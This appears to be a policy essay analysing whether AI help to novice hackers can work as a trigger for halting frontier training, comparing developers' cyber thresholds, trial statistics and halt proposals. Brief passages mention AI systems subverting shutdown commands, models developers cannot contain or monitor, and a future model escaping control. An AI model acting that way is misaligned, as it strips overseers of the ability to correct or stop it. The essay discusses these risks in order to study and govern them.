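Novices could still matter indirectly under OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI tracks a danger only if the outcome is "net new", meaning the same kind of attacker could not have achieved it at the same scale or cost with older tools, such as those of 2021. A break-in that only experts could manage in 2021 might count as net new if a beginner could manage it today. But the danger must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

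OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, sets a much lower threshold. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, and sorts models' cyber abilities into three tiers. The top tier repeats the Critical threshold. The middle tier resembles High but specifies substantial help to "small organizations", which describes an attacker's size rather than skill. The lowest tier includes practical help with live attacks that use known methods, and one of its examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. A model could therefore help a beginner attack several companies and still be in the lowest tier.

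Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has a single level for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google does not specify who receives the uplift. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons does, but refers to people with low to medium resources, who could be highly skilled. Google has also added a lower level for those weapons to cover harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such level for cyberattacks, so a wave of small crimes by novices might not reach any threshold.

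The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks. Only the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic does address cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, which divides it into tiers, and in June Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would treat offensive cyber operations as one of four catastrophic risks.

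Amazon's threshold, with its "moderately skilled actor", comes closer to novices than any of these.

### The EU code and proposed red lines

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has turned it into a template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). According to the template, the code covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". That is the closest any of these official documents comes to novice uplift. However, the template treats lower barriers as one way of enabling large, sophisticated attacks, so a model that helped beginners only with crude phishing would arguably fall outside the definition.

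The code also lets developers set their own thresholds. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign the code must set clear, measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how they use them. METR's template requires at least one tier beyond what a company's models can already do, so a company whose models reached its top tier would have to add another.

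METR offers an example of such a tier that is more specific than anything in the companies' own documents. A model would reach it if it could carry out damaging attacks alone for no more than human experts would cost. To pass METR's test, a model must succeed at least half the time on hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Cost is hardly an obstacle, since a model's attempt at AISI's 32-step attack costs far less than the 20 hours of expert time the attack would otherwise take. The OpenAI models that broke into AISI's hardest network would very probably pass METR's test, though the test involves no novices.

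In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries agreed on several red lines at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. One is that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. This red line concerns attacks by the AI itself, so whether AI helps human attackers is not relevant to it. AI agents did nearly all the work when intruders took access tokens from more than 40 organisations, which looks close to this line. But people started that operation, and the wording leaves unclear how much people can do before an attack no longer counts as autonomous, and how large a loss must be to count as serious.

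Holden Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes tripwires, which are capabilities that should prompt stronger protective measures. One tripwire for chemical and biological weapons is the ability to guide a non-expert. The cyber tripwires are a large boost to a moderately resourced state programme and much faster discovery or exploitation of valuable new security flaws.

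Karnofsky, OpenAI and Anthropic thus all mention low-skilled people in a biological threshold but not in their cyber thresholds. This makes sense because one novice with a biological weapon could kill a great many people, whereas one novice hacker usually does limited damage that the victim can repair. The reasoning is weaker when thousands of companies depend on the same supplier, because a single break-in at the supplier can then reach all of them.

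| Wording | Who gets help | To do what | How much help | Compared with what | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | anyone | carry out attacks on a larger scale | enough to remove a bottleneck | earlier tools, such as those of 2021 | thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Critical | anyone who can state a goal | exploit unknown flaws or carry out new kinds of attack | the model does it all | as for High | as for High |
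| OpenAI, middle legal tier | small organisations | carry out attacks on a larger scale | "substantial" | not stated | over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
| Google | not stated | high-impact attacks | "sufficient" | no generative AI | "severe", with no figure |
| EU code | malicious actors | large, sophisticated attacks | "significantly" lower barriers or greater impact | not stated | developers set the limit |
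| Beijing statement | nobody, as the AI acts alone | carry out an attack | the AI does it all | not applicable | serious financial loss or equivalent |
| Karnofsky | mainly state programmes | cyber operations and exploiting new flaws | a dramatic increase | not stated | no figure |

The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the technique, the stage of the attack and the likely impact. Several of the published thresholds omit at least one of these elements. None gives a number for the amount of help, so a novice trial result, such as RAND's 18-point gain, could not settle whether a model had crossed any of them.

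### Which models their developers have placed at or near a threshold

OpenAI has made the most declarations. In December 2025 it announced that it was preparing as though every new model could reach its High threshold. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise that August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI attributed the improvement mainly to models' ability to work alone for longer. These scores show that models would soon be able to give much stronger help, but they measure the models by themselves, not people using them.

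OpenAI first gave a model a High rating for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. The company released GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. Later models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, also received High ratings.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, met the Critical threshold. It based this on several days of internal tests and expert judgement, but gave no scores. Eleven days later, OpenAI described the evidence that Astra might meet the threshold as preliminary. It cited Astra's progress in programming and cybersecurity, and did not mention novices.

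A developer's declaration that a model has reached a threshold is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the developer may only have been unable to rule it out. OpenAI explains that some of its tests can show that a model falls short of a threshold, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has reached it. The company has therefore sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold without direct evidence that it had. This caution is reasonable, especially since OpenAI also assumes that attackers may get more out of a model than its own testers do.

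Google sets an alert threshold below the level itself to flag models that might reach the level before the next full assessment. In 2025 it announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the cyber alert threshold but had not reached the level. Google based this on the model's results in hacking challenges, not on any trial with novices.

Anthropic's position is harder to classify because its policy has no cyber threshold. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the announcement that launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant risks". It also warned that, without safeguards, people could misuse the model's cyber abilities to cause serious damage. "Threshold" here does not refer to a level the company had defined in advance. Anthropic gave the public a version with safeguards and reserved a less restricted one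 for a small group of defenders. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's latest models, though more organisations can now apply for the less restricted version.

Anthropic has declared that one of its models crossed a threshold for helping low-skilled people, but only in biology and chemistry. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. It reports cyber tests in a separate chapter, outside the assessments that its policy requires, and these also test the model alone. On those tests, which include exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 showed the strongest overall cyber abilities of any model Anthropic had released by September.

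None of these cyber declarations gave novice uplift as its reason, so they don't prove that AI has crossed a novice threshold. They do strengthen the case indirectly, because open models are catching up with the models concerned, and anyone can now download abilities that American companies considered dangerous enough for special safeguards. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's narrow tasks, though not necessarily in long attacks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks.

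### Four ways to word a novice threshold

The published thresholds mostly don't cover novices, so a trigger based on novices would need its own wording. Depending on how strict that wording was, AI could have crossed the threshold years ago or could still be far from it.

| AI has crossed the threshold if… | Verdict | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| it gives novices any help with phishing or simple malware | yes, by 2024 at the latest | beginners could already buy much of this help |
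| it measurably raises the share of novices who complete an attack | very likely, with agents | no randomised trial has given agents to complete novices |
| novices can attack unpatched systems without an expert's help | probably, during 2026 | the evidence is mostly from practice targets, plus one attacker whose skill investigators inferred |
| novices cause severe damage | no public evidence of it | a lack of past disasters says little about rare future ones |

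A threshold of **any help with phishing or simple malware** has clearly been crossed. By 2024, AI could write phishing emails that did about as well as experts' in a controlled test, and some criminal chatbots had been producing usable malicious code since 2023. The finding is clear mostly because the threshold is so low that software that corrected a scammer's grammar would also cross it. If the threshold required more help than a phishing kit provides, it would be less certain that AI had crossed it, particularly for the early chatbots.

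**A measurable rise in completed attacks.** Whether this threshold has been crossed depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the trigger requires a gain of at least 10 percentage points. RAND measured a gain of 18 points for novices on its easiest attack chain, but its trial was too small to show whether the true gain was above or below 10. On this data, a rule that required proof of a 10-point gain would not have halted training, but a rule that applied unless the developer could rule out such a gain would have halted it.

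Proof would take a large trial. To establish a gain of at least 10 points from a measured gain of 18, the margin of error must be below 8 points. With success rates of 41% and 59%, the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = 1.96² × (0.41 × 0.59 + 0.59 × 0.41) ÷ 0.08² ≈ 290

That makes about 580 people in total, nearly four times as many as in RAND's trial. As long as trials stay small, requiring proof that a threshold has been crossed would therefore favour inaction, and requiring proof that it hasn't would favour a halt.

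Agents make a trial with novices easier to run, because a larger effect can be detected with fewer participants. Novices with the agent that solved RAND's challenges would very likely do measurably better than novices without it. Yu and colleagues' trial, in which trained testers gained 50 points from an agent, also suggests this. The lack of a trial with novices is still a real gap, but the verdict depends much less on it than it would have in 2025.

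**Attacks on unpatched systems.** An unpatched system has a known flaw that its owner has not fixed, although a fix exists. Sperisen and colleagues expected novices to be able to exploit many such systems by mid-2026 or soon after, and free agent programs and stronger open models have since made this more likely. One attacker reportedly broke into 14 companies using vague prompts, which suggests that someone with little skill has already done something similar.

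Some of the disagreement is about what counts as having no expert help. Experts wrote the agent software and trained the model, just as they wrote the tools that script kiddies use. A more useful rule is that no expert takes part in the attack or prepares code for that particular flaw. RAND's retest nearly meets this rule, since the researchers stepped in only occasionally, when a process stopped responding. The word "can" is also ambiguous. If one novice in 20 succeeds, then some novices can carry out the attack, which is what matters to a victim, even though a typical novice can't.

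Even if this verdict is right, it does not show that novices can do what OpenAI's High level describes. That level concerns reasonably well-defended targets or the automated discovery of important flaws, and a server with a known, unpatched flaw is an easier target.

**Severe damage.** No public evidence shows a novice causing damage on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. OpenAI's legal threshold is $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If each of the 14 companies had lost a hypothetical $5 million, the total from all 14 separate incidents would be $70 million, or 7% of that threshold.

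OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its bar at "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage, more than any cyberattack so far is known to have caused. A White House estimate put the damage from NotPetya, the 2017 malware that the US government blames on the Russian military, at about $10 billion. That is a twentieth of $200 billion, the lowest figure that would meet the bar. A trigger that required realised harm of that size would not have responded to NotPetya, one of the worst cyberattacks in history, let alone to anything a novice has done.

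Whether novices could cause severe damage is a separate and much harder question. If *N* novices each have an independent chance *p* of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For 10,000 novices, this is about 1% if *p* is one in a million, and almost 10% if *p* is one in 100,000. No experiment could tell those two values of *p* apart, and a year without a disaster would be likely with either. The lack of severe harm so far is therefore good evidence that novices won't cause an immediate catastrophe, but it does little to show that the risk is negligible.

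### Whether available help is enough

People who accept every finding above can still disagree about whether AI has crossed a novice threshold, because some would count the help available to novices, while others would count only harm that has already happened.

The argument for counting available help, whether or not it has led to harm, is that a threshold is most useful before the damage occurs. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI accepts that developers may need strong safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Evidence of harm also arrives late and incomplete. That delay could be harmful with open models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released.

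The opposing argument is that it is reasonable to ask for more than a successful demonstration before doing something as expensive as halting training. Chatbots offered beginners help for three years, but Hughes and colleagues found that hardly any of those on the forums turned it into working attacks. On that record, the availability of help was a poor predictor of harm. Search engines and public hacking tutorials also help novices, and hardly anyone proposes halting computer science because of them. Defenders use the same models too.

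The forum record is a weaker objection now that agents do much of the work that chatbots left to beginners. The gap between the help available to novices and what they achieve with it has probably narrowed. But the availability of help still doesn't show how many novices will choose to attack anyone.

A compromise is to count only help that goes beyond what people already have. Anthropic takes roughly this approach in a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which it published to give companies and governments common terms. IT Brief reports that the draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A model that had found the flaw before its public disclosure would have greatly helped attackers, but one that finds it today adds nothing, because ordinary scanners and existing models can find it too. Under the draft, however, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially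 reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires. This second condition is important for novices because an agent that exploits Log4Shell for them may help them a great deal, even if they gain nothing from learning that the flaw exists.

The wording of most thresholds now in force supports counting help that a model could give, even if nobody has used it. OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, so a model could reach them before anyone had misused it. Google's cyber level falls between capability and actual harm because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. Capability tests cannot measure all three. Google considers the number and severity of related past incidents only after a model has reached the level, when it decides whether the risk that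 remains after safeguards is acceptable. Critics who say that nothing has happened yet therefore have a reasonable argument about how strong the safeguards should be, but a weaker one about whether a model has reached the level.

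## Whether a trigger that has already been met can still halt training

AI crossed the novice threshold by 2024 under the loosest definition, and developers kept training. Novice uplift may therefore seem useless as a trigger.

### The argument that the trigger is useless

No published work seems to set this argument out in full. A reconstruction of it goes like this:

1. Novices already have AI help with cyberattacks.
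2. The trigger depends only on whether they have it.
3. A condition that is already true cannot signal when to stop.
4. So the trigger cannot govern future training.

Whether the trigger has already been met depends on how much help it requires AI to give novices. No public evidence shows novices causing severe damage with AI's help, so anyone who calls the trigger useless because it has already been met must be referring to one of the lower thresholds.

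If a trigger is worded as a yes-or-no question about whether novices anywhere in the world have the help, then once any model gives it to them, the trigger is met for every developer, probably for good. But a trigger can also apply to each new model separately, as OpenAI's Critical level does. OpenAI had to ask whether Astra might reach that level, and it will have to ask again about the next model. This kind of trigger can be met more than once, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

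The claim that a true condition cannot signal when to stop is right about warnings. The usual rule for updating on evidence is:

odds of danger after checking = odds before × (chance the condition holds if the next model is dangerous ÷ chance it holds if the next model is safe)

Novices already have today's tools, so the chance that the trigger is met is 100% whatever the next model turns out to be like. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and nobody can learn anything about the next model by checking the trigger.

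This is a real loss, because governments need warning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Agreeing on a trigger well in advance leaves time to set up inspections and decide who has to stop. If the condition has already been met when people agree on it, all of that work will be late.

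However, a rule can require something without giving any warning. If swimmers must stay out of the water when the red flag is up, someone who arrives to find it already flying must still stay out. Similarly, if novices already have real help, the rule "Stop training once novices have real help" requires developers to stop now. The fact that the trigger has already been met therefore does not show that it cannot govern future training.

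### Taking the trigger literally

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) comes close to this literal reading in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and replies to Amodei, who wants to slow down, that the driver has to stop the car. Häggström fears superintelligence, not beginners with hacking tools, but by the same logic, a danger that has already arrived is a reason to act on the rule rather than drop it.

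A literal halt would be hard to end. If training may resume only when novices no longer have AI's help, one obstacle is that nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Defences could instead improve until AI no longer gets beginners into any system that matters, but that could take many years. A pause that the trigger's proposer meant to be short would in effect be indefinite.

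Most people would refuse such a halt, and they could have several reasons. One is that novice uplift turned out to be a poor proxy for more serious danger. Someone might have chosen it believing that a model able to help beginners would also be close to doing something much worse. If the help then came early and the harm stayed modest, it would be reasonable to change the trigger based on that evidence.

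Amodei's own history fits this explanation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable. On this view, a trigger that went off in 2024 would have stopped training too soon. But companies could also have used the extra time to patch their systems, and governments could have used it to write rules. Amodei also runs a company that would have had to stop training.

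Another explanation is that people would accept a halt only if their competitors halted too. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, collects such statements. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing, and Amodei said something similar about slowing down. In these statements, neither man promised to stop alone, so continuing to train doesn't break their word.

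The least flattering explanation is that people supported the trigger only while AI was far from meeting it. Outsiders can judge this only by what those people do next. Someone who sincerely thinks the old trigger was a poor proxy should be able to write down a new one before AI meets it, and say what they will do when that happens. If they also replace the new trigger as soon as keeping it requires a sacrifice, then they didn't drop the old one because it was a poor proxy.

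Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he gives no condition that anyone else can check. OpenAI's two-week pause in one kind of training over the summer is better evidence of willingness to stop, because the company gave something up, though not very much.

None of these explanations shows that the trigger was badly designed for its purpose. But a rule does no good if nobody will follow it, and few were ever likely to follow one that requires an indefinite halt to training over phishing emails.

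### What a halt could do once the weights are out

A common objection is that a halt would come too late because criminals already have the models. They do have today's models, but whether they get future ones depends on who stops training.

AISI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months. Suppose closed developers stop training on a certain day, and call their best models on that day the frozen frontier. The table uses AISI's estimate to show how many months of progress the best open model is behind or ahead of that frontier.

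| Who stops | Day of the halt | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4–7 behind | between 1 behind and 2 ahead | 5–8 ahead |
| Closed developers only, and open ones keep their pace | 4–7 behind | between 1 behind and 2 ahead | 5–8 ahead |
| Closed developers only, and open ones slow to half their pace | 4–7 behind | 1–4 behind | between 1 behind and 2 ahead |
| Everybody | 4–7 behind | 4–7 behind | 4–7 behind |

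The first two rows are identical. If open developers make all their progress independently, a halt by closed developers does not limit the strongest tools a novice can run without guardrails. Open models reach the level at which closed models stopped in 4 to 7 months and continue to improve.

Open developers probably aren't that independent, though. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less to gain by stealing from American companies or distilling their models. Distilling means training a model on a stronger one's answers. If this halved their pace, they would need 8 to 14 months to reach the frozen frontier. The halving is only an illustrative assumption, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real figure. Reproducing a method that somebody else has shown to work is also generally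 easier than finding the next one, so open developers might slow down further once they had nobody to follow.

If every developer stops training, criminals will keep GLM-5.2, Kimi K3.1 Pro and every uncensored copy of them, but they won't get stronger models from new training. The danger could still grow, because better agent software could make the old models more useful to beginners, who would also keep learning how to use them. The Chinese companies that make the leading open models would have to agree to the halt, and someone would have to monitor their compliance.

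The lag could change. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that the lag has roughly held so far, but the next jump might depend on something harder to copy.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. A halt by closed developers would lengthen that time for abilities closed models already have only if it also slowed open developers down. It could also reduce how often security teams face stronger attacks than they have prepared for. At present, a team that has prepared for one level of attack can expect a stronger one within months. But during a halt the team would also go without the stronger closed models it might have used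 for defence, which Amodei counts among the best protection against misuse.

Nobody can recall released weights, so a halt is unlikely to fix the present problem, but it could still help prevent the next one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats irreversibility as the main reason to assess open-weight models before release. The same reasoning applies to training when a developer intends to publish whatever it trains, because the decision to train is then close to the last one that anybody can reverse.

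### When no single model adds much

A trigger that concerns each new model may never go off if it compares that model with the AI tools people already have.

A case from biology shows how this happens. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested how well the model could answer practical questions relevant to biological weapons. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Anyone deciding whether to release one of these models could fairly say it added almost nothing to what people could already download. Yet the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Although no single release seemed to have caused this, a few years of releases had together put near-expert answers to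 these questions on the open internet.

The same comparison shows a large gain for a company that makes a sudden advance, because all the other models are weaker, but no gain for a company that matches that advance months later. For example, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, the research group Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws.

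Suppose the leader keeps its model behind guardrails and the follower publishes its weights. The trigger would stop the leader's training and let the follower continue, even though the follower's release permanently gives everyone the ability. Someone worried about novices would want nearly the opposite. Comparing open models only with other open models would fix part of the problem, since Kimi K3.1 Pro would then count as a large advance over Kimi K3.

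### Four ways to repair it

The simplest fix is a severity floor, so that help that could lead only to small crimes wouldn't meet the trigger. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October contains one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the bill would let the US government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people. The draft covers a model's release and use, not its training, but a training trigger could use the same floor.

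A severity floor makes the trigger informative again, because no novice is known to have done enough damage to meet it. But it excludes the harm novices are most likely to do. If beginners carried out 20,000 attacks that cost $50,000 each, the total would be $1 billion, but none of the attacks would meet a floor applied to each incident separately. Requiring the risk to be imminent adds another problem, because by the time anyone can show that a novice is about to cause a disaster, halting training won't stop it.

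Safety advocates attacked the draft for related reasons. According to Stanciuc, they complained that blocking a dangerous model would be much harder under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court each time. The only part of the draft that Anthropic has promised to rewrite concerns how far it would override state laws.

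Measuring AI's help to novices against a fixed date, such as 2023, would capture small gains as they add up, but once the trigger was met, it would stay met. Setting several levels would help with this. For example, developers might have to add safeguards when a model raises novices' success rate by 10 points over the 2023 tools, restrict its release at 30 points, and stop training at 60. AI may have already passed the lowest level, but the higher ones could still provide a warning.

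The numbers here are invented, and choosing real ones would be contentious. Rising thresholds like these can also become impossible to meet. If 45% of novices could complete an attack with the tools of 2023, no model can add more than 55 percentage points, so a threshold of 60 could never be met. The testers would have to switch to harder attacks, and developers would then argue about which ones to use.

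A trigger could instead depend on the speed of change, for example by halting training if novices' success rate rises by more than 10 points in six months. This suits people who worry mainly about defenders falling behind. But a steady rise of five points every six months would add 40 points in four years without meeting the trigger. And after a sudden jump, the trigger would no longer be met once progress slowed, although novices would keep the abilities they had gained.

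It is also hard to measure how fast uplift is rising. A trial with 200 people in each group measures uplift to within about 10 percentage points. A change in uplift is the difference between two trials, so its margin of error is √2 times as large, or about 14 points. Even trials of this size, far bigger than RAND's, could not reliably detect the 10-point rise that was supposed to halt training. Tests of models working alone would be quicker and more precise, but they don't measure how much AI helps novices.

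The remaining repair is to have novice uplift trigger a requirement for safeguards and to use a separate condition for halting training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes a similar division from an earlier framework. Its "red lines" are outcomes that nobody should accept, and its "yellow lines" are early signs that developers need stronger protection. Novice uplift would make a sensible yellow line. The condition for halting training could be that a developer cannot contain or monitor the model it is building, which was OpenAI's concern about Astra.

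This is the most promising of the four because its remedy suits the danger. Guardrails seem to hold back beginners more than experts, so improving them is a sensible response when AI helps beginners. Anyone can remove an open model's guardrails, so the safeguard for those models would have to be a decision about whether to publish the weights. According to the framework, nobody has yet set thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

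Supporters of the original trigger could fairly object that this gives up the trigger, because novice uplift would no longer halt anything and developers already add safeguards when their models become more dangerous. The repair is worth having only if the other condition could stop a training run and can be checked by someone other than the developer.

### Restricted release instead of a halt

When models' cyber abilities have increased sharply, developers have mostly restricted access and continued training the next model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. It has given later Mythos models to defenders under similar restrictions.

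For a closed model, restricted release is about as direct a way as any to keep novices from using it for attacks. A beginner who can't get an account gets no help from the model, and defenders get a head start. Approved users can also still benefit from the model, which a halt would have prevented.

The protection is temporary, though. Each new closed model shows open developers what is possible and may give them something to distil, so the head start lasts only about as long as open models take to catch up. It can end sooner if outsiders gain access to the closed model. Criminal sellers already advertise accounts meant for vetted security teams, and a thief who copied the weights would have the model without any restrictions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage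 of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models' weights and improve alignment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Many of these may have been minor, but the number suggests that restricted models had been less secure than the word "restricted" implies.

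By the end of November Anthropic had gone further and paused the general release of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026) writes in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’* that the pause is to last until Anthropic's classifiers for catching misuse improve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff are also moving to safety work.

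Pausing release until misuse filters improve is very close to the repaired trigger, in which help for attackers leads to safeguards rather than a halt. The six-week delay does affect training, but Amodei told readers that no security incident prompted it, and novices do not seem to have been the reason either. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic decides what counts as satisfactory, so others cannot easily predict what it will do.

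### What the current halt proposals would stop

None of the main proposals for slowing or halting AI uses novice uplift as its trigger. They differ widely in what would start a halt and what would end it.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules for reviewing models. It would also ban superintelligence permanently. People who broke these rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the bill's summary calls "the corporate death penalty". The pause would have a defined end, and because it would start with the law itself, nobody would first have to show that AI had crossed a threshold.

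The permanent ban is more vulnerable to the novice trigger's problem of having already been met. It covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that current models already qualify. If they do, the new agency would have to supervise the destruction of products that much of the population uses, and if they don't, the bill needs to define its threshold more clearly. MeriTalk reports that the ban also covers systems with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

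The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and the summary gives unauthorised cyberattacks as an example. Removing them may be hard, since Moonshot AI's attempt to keep hacking skills out of Kimi K3.1 Pro largely failed. An American law also couldn't directly stop the Chinese companies that make the leading open models, though the bill would require the government to seek international agreements and use export controls.

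Amodei wants something much milder. In his September essay he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November he called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", mostly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and AI has great benefits. But parts of his November plan for legislation could stop particular training runs. In Parekh's summary, government or licensed testers could block a company's internal training as well as its releases, and capability thresholds would block models whose safety and security had not kept up with their capabilities. This is a considerable change in six weeks, since the draft that leaked in October covered only release and use.

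Those thresholds could have every problem the novice trigger has. Much will depend on whether they include numbers, what baseline they use and who must prove that safety has kept up. One advantage is that they compare a model's abilities with its protections, so a threshold that AI has already crossed would still apply, and each new model would need better protection than the last.

The plan also includes a waiting period. In a passage Häggström quotes, Amodei suggests that for perhaps 60 to 90 days, companies should not be able to use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself.

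| Proposal | What starts it | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar, pause | passage of the law | advanced AI development | a working regulator with rules for reviewing models |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | passage of the law | superintelligence | nothing |
| Amodei, thresholds | a model whose safety hasn't kept up with its abilities | that model's training or deployment | presumably, better safety |
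| Amodei, waiting period | a significantly more capable model | its use in improving later models | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| Anthropic, voluntary wait | a model that advances the frontier | its use in improving later models | 14 days |
| Häggström | the present danger | the attempt to build superintelligence | nothing |

Häggström finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which nobody could stop it. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, while six of Amodei's 60-to-90-day waits would add about 12 to 18 months.

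Both sums assume that progress stops completely during the wait, but it would only slow down. The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. In 14 days without any AI, researchers would do about as much work as they usually do in seven days with it, so they would lose about seven days. Anthropic's rule still lets them use the previous model, so the loss would probably be smaller.

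The six-week delay is more substantial. Lotz quotes Amodei's point that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also between a fifth and a third of the lag that AISI measured for open models. But if other companies keep training, open developers can learn from them instead, so Anthropic's delay may not hold open models back at all.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but considers the best safety standards Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate". He also agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. If they are right, the fear of losing the race is a weaker reason to reject a short halt than many in the industry suggest.

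Häggström wants Anthropic to stop training and raise awareness whatever its rivals do, because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. This argument has some force if the danger is that a company's own future model escapes control, because the company can remove its own contribution to that risk. The argument is much weaker for novice cyberattacks. A beginner without access to Claude's successors could use another company's assistant or download an open model, so one company's halt would protect very few victims unless it persuaded others to follow.
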